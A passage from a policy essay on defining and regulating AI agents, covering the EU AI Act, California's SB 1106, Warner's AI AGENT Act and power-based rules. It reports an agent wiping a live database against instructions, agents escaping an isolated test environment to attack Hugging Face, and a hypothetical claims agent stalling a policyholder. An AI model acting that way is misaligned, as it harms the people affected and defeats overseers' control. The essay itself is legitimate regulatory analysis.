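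The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows two other parts of the Act that limit this. A component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its maker calls it. The Act also determines a system's intended purpose partly from the provider's sales materials, so a provider that made bolder claims to customers than to its regulator, as Tesla did, would supply evidence against itself.

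### Checking the answers

The EU's registration rule improves on New York City's hiring law, under which researchers couldn't tell why an employer had disclosed nothing. An EU provider that claims an exemption has to register the claim and be ready to show its reasons, so authorities at least have a list of claims to check.

Random audits would show how many of the answers are wrong. Suppose New York's labor department picked 100 of the 750 notices at random and read each employer's budgets, software contracts and internal memos about the layoffs. If it found no false answers, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of all the notices contained one. If it found ten, the likely total across all 750 would be around 75. Either result would be much better evidence about automation in New York than the current count of zero. New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence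 workforce impact transparency act* (2026), a bill introduced in January 2026, would be a step toward such checks. It would add to the layoff statute a question about whether automation caused the losses "in whole or in part", and create a two-year pilot to evaluate compliance and the accuracy of the data.

Fines matter because an employer can compare the cost of an honest answer with the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a truthful "yes" would cost the large insurer $40,000 in legal work and lost goodwill, and the state audits one notice in 20. The fine would have to be above $800,000 for lying to cost more than telling the truth. California's civil penalty is at most $500 a day, or $30,000 over 60 days, which wouldn't deter this insurer even if the state audited every notice.

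It isn't clear that the California penalty would apply to an employer that sent its notice on time but left out the part about AI. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that SB 951 left the penalty provisions unchanged, and those punish an employer that fails to give notice. The employer could argue that it had given notice. The state's Labor Commissioner can examine an employer's books and records, so officials could at least find out what had happened.

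Heavier fines are difficult to justify while the question is vague, because it is hard to prove that an employer lied about whether AI was a "substantial" cause of dismissals. A form could instead ask for facts, such as whether software now does tasks that the dismissed workers did a year earlier, and which tasks. The fines should also apply to a false "yes", since some companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Officials could easily compare each notice with what the employer told its investors in the same quarter.

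A regulator could also classify systems itself, as the British government does for self-driving vehicles. That works for a small number of car models, but would be slow and expensive for every program that an employer uses. California's inventory would be more manageable because the latest survey covered only 182 agencies. The technology department could start from the state's software contracts, although Porat said that a contract doesn't show whether or how an agency uses the software. The department would still have to ask the agencies, but it could ask about a named product instead of a legal category. Private firms could also report what their systems do and leave the classification to officials. The insurer would report that its agent pays claims under $500 and scores twelve clerks, and an official would decide which rules apply.

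## Do these definitions fit AI agents?

Most of the definitions in use suit software that produces a score or a recommendation, comes from one developer and keeps doing the job it was sold to do. What an AI agent does can change with its settings, so a firm's report on its agent describes only how the agent was set up that day. If an insurer connected its claims agent to the company's email, for example, its earlier report would be out of date even though the software was the same.

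### What agents change

An agent can do harm through many small acts, none of which looks like a decision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts when employees asked, and ended the month at a loss. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the Wall Street Journal tried that version in its own building, Claude lost more than $1,000, ordered live fish and gave away a PlayStation.

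Laws that cover "a decision" are hard to apply when an AI agent affects someone through a series of small steps. Suppose an insurer's AI agent handles a $12,000 claim by asking for the same invoice three times, ordering a second inspection and moving the file to a slower queue, until the policyholder gives up. The agent has never refused the claim, so a clerk has no refusal to review. A court might treat the delay as a refusal, but the policyholder would need the agent's log, which the insurer holds, to show the pattern.

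Agents also hand work to other agents and use tools from firms the user has never heard of. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a firm supplying such a tool is neither a model provider nor a system provider under the EU AI Act, so the Act relies mostly on contracts to make that firm share information. A single incident can also involve many agents. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine cites METR's finding that more than 1,200 agents coordinated through over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 carried out the attack. A law that classified each agent individually would have to distinguish those 700 from the rest.

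The user can also change an agent's permissions after the sale, as the insurer can with its $500 limit. Instructions differ from permissions because an agent may be able to act against them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a company's live database, with data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on all changes. The user had told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but it still had the access it needed to do so. A definition based on the user's instructions would have classed it as an agent that couldn't act alone.

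### California's attempt to define "agentic AI"

California's SB 1106 shows how hard it is to define agents. The state Senate passed it 39 to 0 in May 2026 as a bill about data brokers, and FastDemocracy lists it as *Data brokers* (2026). In June its sponsor, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, replaced the contents with a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence". He argued that without the distinctions it draws, the legislature could regulate some tools too much and others too little. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, said it would be the first definition of the term in any federal or state law.

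The June text covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output depends partly on chance. The system also had to be capable of all of the following, "alone or in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence":

- pursuing multistep or abstract objectives by dynamically breaking up or delegating tasks
- taking actions, such as running code, making purchases or logging in to accounts
- getting out of its own network or shell, or the user's (a shell is the program through which a computer accepts typed commands)

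It excluded systems that could respond only to direct prompts and had no network or shell access.

CAIDP supported the bill but objected to this wording. It argued that "stochastic" describes today's language models, so the definition wouldn't cover an agent built another way, and an enforcement agency would have to establish how random a system was before acting. Requiring all three capabilities would exclude a system that carried out tasks and used outside services but couldn't leave its network independently. CAIDP also expected specific items, such as making purchases, to become outdated.

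CAIDP's first two objections are strong. A developer can set most language models to always choose the most likely next token, which removes the deliberate randomness, and could then argue that the model is no longer stochastic. But CAIDP's own wording would miss a single agent working alone, because it covers AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents" that performs any one of several functions.

The committee's staff offered a simpler definition, which covers an AI system "composed of one or more agents" that can break up tasks, adapt to changing conditions, and select, direct or execute actions toward complex objectives. It includes outside tools only as an example.

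The staff drew on the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a February 2026 paper that compared existing definitions. According to a companion OECD article, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, uses tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapts. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up complex objectives and pursue them over long periods with little supervision.

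The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection adopted a new text from Cabaldon instead of the staff's wording or CAIDP's. The July version drops "stochastic" and no longer requires network access. It covers an AI system that can work toward multistep or abstract goals by splitting them up itself or handing parts to other systems, that changes course based on results without waiting for instructions, and that can "act in the world", for example by running code or making purchases. The last example in the text is incomplete and ends at "operating outside its own". The exclusion is almost unchanged.

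### Four systems under five wordings

Consider how these texts would treat four systems:

- The *trading bot* buys a share when its price falls 5 percent below the 30-day average and sells when it rises 5 percent above, using its owner's brokerage account. The owner wrote the rules.
- The *chatbot* answers questions and has no tools.
- The *coding agent* fixes faults in a sealed copy of a company's software. It can run programs there but can't reach any network.
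- The *group* handles claims for the insurer. One agent plans the work, another reads the documents, another sets the amount, and the last one pays.

| System | June text | CAIDP | Committee staff | July text | OECD's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading bot | escapes | escapes | escapes | escapes | neither |
| Chatbot | escapes | escapes | probably escapes | escapes | neither |
| Coding agent | escapes | escapes if it works alone | covered | covered, but open to dispute | AI agent |
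| Group | unclear | covered | covered | covered if it is one system | agentic AI |

The trading bot is the only one of the first three systems that spends money, but none of the definitions cover it because they all require AI. California defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs. A bot that follows rules its owner wrote doesn't infer anything, and neither did Robodebt's averaging formula.

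The chatbot is excluded for a better reason, since it can only talk. The staff's wording excludes it slightly less clearly, because a chatbot that plans a wedding and tells the user what to do next could be said to "select" or "direct" actions.

The June text does not cover the coding agent, but only because the agent has no way out of its sealed environment. The agent could still introduce a flaw that the company later ships to customers. The July text covers it because running code counts as acting. Its developer could argue that the exclusion applies because the agent responds only to a programmer's direct requests and lacks network access. The exclusion is for a system that "lacks network egress or shell access", and it is unclear whether lacking one of the two is enough.

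The June text is circular when applied to the four agents. The paying agent counts as agentic only if it has all three capabilities in conjunction with other *agentic* AI, and the same condition applies to the others. The text is therefore consistent with treating all four as agentic or none of them. The July text drops the phrase about conjunction, so the answer depends on whether the four agents form one system. They probably do if the insurer bought them as a package. If four vendors sold one each, every vendor could say that its own product performs only one step.

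A firm could also redesign the group cheaply to escape each wording:

- To escape the June text, the paying agent could write its payment order to a file, which an ordinary program would send to the bank. The AI would never leave its network, and the ordinary program isn't stochastic AI, so it couldn't supply the missing capability.
- To escape the staff's wording and the July text, an engineer could replace the planning agent with a fixed order of steps. The other agents would still read, value and pay claims, but arguably nothing would be breaking a goal into tasks.
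- To escape CAIDP's wording, the insurer could merge the four agents into one.

Policyholders would notice no difference after any of these changes.

SB 1106 did not become law. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists it as "Hold in committee", without a reason. On the same day the committee passed SB 947, which regulates the use of software in dismissals and discipline rather than defining a class of machine, as SB 1106 would have. These votes are weak evidence of a preference for regulating specific acts, especially since nobody had registered opposition to SB 1106.

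The gaps would have mattered little at first because the bill's duties were light. It would have required state emergency officials to consider agents in their recommendations on threats to critical infrastructure, and the technology department to list the agents that state agencies use. But other laws borrow definitions, as California's definition of AI shows, and the same gaps could matter much more in a liability statute.

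The OECD's distinction would make a poor legal boundary for a similar reason. An agent that starts its own helpers halfway through a task would change from an AI agent into agentic AI and then back. A law that placed heavier duties on agentic AI would encourage firms to sell one large agent in place of several small ones. The paper is more useful for its intended purpose, which is to clarify terms for researchers and policymakers. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports that all 18 sources the paper reviewed mentioned objectives and outputs, while only four mentioned data or input. The OECD paper also separates autonomy, the capacity to act without a person, from agency, which involves forming goals and reasoning about them. A thermostat, for example, has autonomy but not agency.

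### Europe's answer: no separate category

The EU has no legal definition of "AI agent". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the same rules apply. Since August 2026, for example, an agent that interacts with people has had to meet the Act's transparency rules. The Commission says an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, since it usually has an interface. It can't be more exact without a legal definition of agents, and it describes its views as preliminary. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reported that the views raised questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems.

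A language model with an interface clearly infers, so whether the Act covers AI agents is probably not the main difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the problem is how well the rules fit them. Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that status depends largely on the use the provider intended, but a general-purpose agent has no single intended use.

The Commission addressed this in draft guidelines of May 2026. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses across all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if other materials suggest such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Suppose the insurer buys an office agent for email and scheduling. If its terms forbid evaluating staff but its instructions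 explain how to rank a sales team, the agent is high-risk.

If the developer's materials consistently exclude high-risk use and the insurer uses the agent to score its clerks anyway, the insurer becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer must then share documents and known limitations and give access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A careful exclusion keeps the developer's own product out of the high-risk category and ends its duty to help, leaving the insurer responsible for a system whose workings only the developer knows. This is harsh, though the insurer could avoid it by reading the terms and buying a different product.

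Some duties also fit agents poorly. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which makes sense for a program that reads images, because its output can be checked against known answers. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. There may be no correct answer to check its decisions against. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so it is not yet clear how regulators will handle this.

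### A duty on whoever provides the agent

The June discussion draft of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines an agent by the authority that a user gives it. It covers a "custodial user agent", a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. The authorization has to be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform is large if it has more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. The agent's provider is whoever operates or offers it, including people who run one for themselves.

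Under the draft, an agent must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, not benefit itself at the user's expense, and record its actions in real time. No contract can waive these duties. The provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission, and large platforms must give registered agents access on the same terms as the user. Providers therefore gain by being covered, as Korean firms did when they claimed a tax credit for automation equipment, which makes self-classification easier to trust.

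The draft also lets an agent pass its authority to another company's agent, but only with the user's express permission, and the second agent then has the same duties. Delegating to helpers run by the same provider doesn't seem to require separate permission.

The results for the four systems differ greatly from those under SB 1106. The trading bot is covered if the brokerage is large enough, since the definition doesn't mention AI. *AI AGENT Act*, a summary from Senator Warner's office, likewise describes agents as able to act "autonomously or according to preestablished rules". The chatbot and the coding agent aren't covered because they don't deal with a platform on anyone's behalf. The group's paying agent isn't covered either, unless it works through a large platform on a user's behalf.

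The draft's duties are weaker than they look because it places them on the agent, which is software, and requires the provider only to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance. For enforcement, it treats a "pattern or practice" of violations as the provider's, so a single disastrous purchase might not count. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the duties as effectively the provider's, and notes two gaps in the version Warner introduced on July 21, 2026. The bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's own browser and acts as the user, which gives providers a way around the registered route. It also doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user or who bears the loss from a mistake, so courts would still have to rely on the law of electronic agents and authority.

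Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the technology is ready for these duties. Reliable records of why an agent acted don't yet exist, and when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. It can also be hard to distinguish an agent that misjudges what a shopper wants from one that favors its provider. Goodman adds that law can force the technology to improve if the institutions behind the law are strong enough. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* would go further than Warner and impose a duty of loyalty on the developer of the underlying model as well as on the firm that offers the agent.

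The U.S. Senate referred S. 5051 to its commerce committee the day Warner introduced it, and the bill appears to have gone no further.

### A category for agents, or rules on the powers they receive

Supporters of a separate category can point to duties that make sense only for agents. A chatbot can be tested by checking its answers, but testing an agent requires watching it work through a whole task, including what it does when a step fails. An agent also needs a log of its actions and a way to stop it mid-task. These duties apply before any harm occurs, so the law has to specify which systems they cover.

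Rules could instead attach to the powers that someone grants to software, such as paying, signing contracts or dismissing staff. Suppose a law required anyone who lets software pay out more than $10,000 a month, without a person approving each payment, to set a cap, keep a log and be able to stop the payments at once. It would cover the trading bot and the claims group if they handled that much money, but not the chatbot or the coding agent. The insurer could not avoid the law by merging the group's agents, fixing the order of steps or sending the payment order through an ordinary program, because its software would still pay the same claims from its account.

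An auditor could also apply this test easily, because the bank's records show what left the account and the insurer's settings show who gave the software access. It doesn't matter how many vendors supplied the parts. Similarly, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that regulators look at an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings, and use contract, tort and financial law. According to PPC Land, the OECD's paper also calls for future work to classify systems by criteria that include their access to tools.

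Rules based on a system's powers can cover too much or too little. Ordinary payroll software pays out far more than $10,000 a month, often after one person approves the whole batch. A drafter could limit the rule to software that chooses whom or how much to pay, but then lawyers would argue about what counts as choosing. A law that lists only paying, signing and dismissing wouldn't have covered the agent that wiped the database. An agent that can use a web browser and a saved credit card can pay, sign and delete whether or not anyone meant it to, so the law would have to be based on the access an agent has rather than the job it was given.

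A system can also cause harm without any formal power, for example when a clerk refuses a claim on a chatbot's recommendation. Laws about how much of a decision a human makes cover that case, and a rule about formal powers would not replace them.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder case, because the agents used access that nobody had granted them. A rule based on the powers an agent has been granted would have required nothing of OpenAI before the attack, and a developer applying the June text of SB 1106 might have concluded that agents in an isolated environment couldn't leave their network. Only a duty based on what a model can do, whatever its permissions, applies early enough. The EU places such duties on the developers of the most capable models. Under its voluntary code of practice, they test a model with tools attached, and the Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive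 in designating a model as posing systemic risk.

Rules on powers seem the better choice for most uses, because the insurer's payments and dismissals are easier to identify than the point at which its software becomes an agent. A broad category like the staff's would still be useful for inventories and research, where a wrong classification does little harm. Neither approach would be enough for the few developers whose agents might get past the limits set for them.
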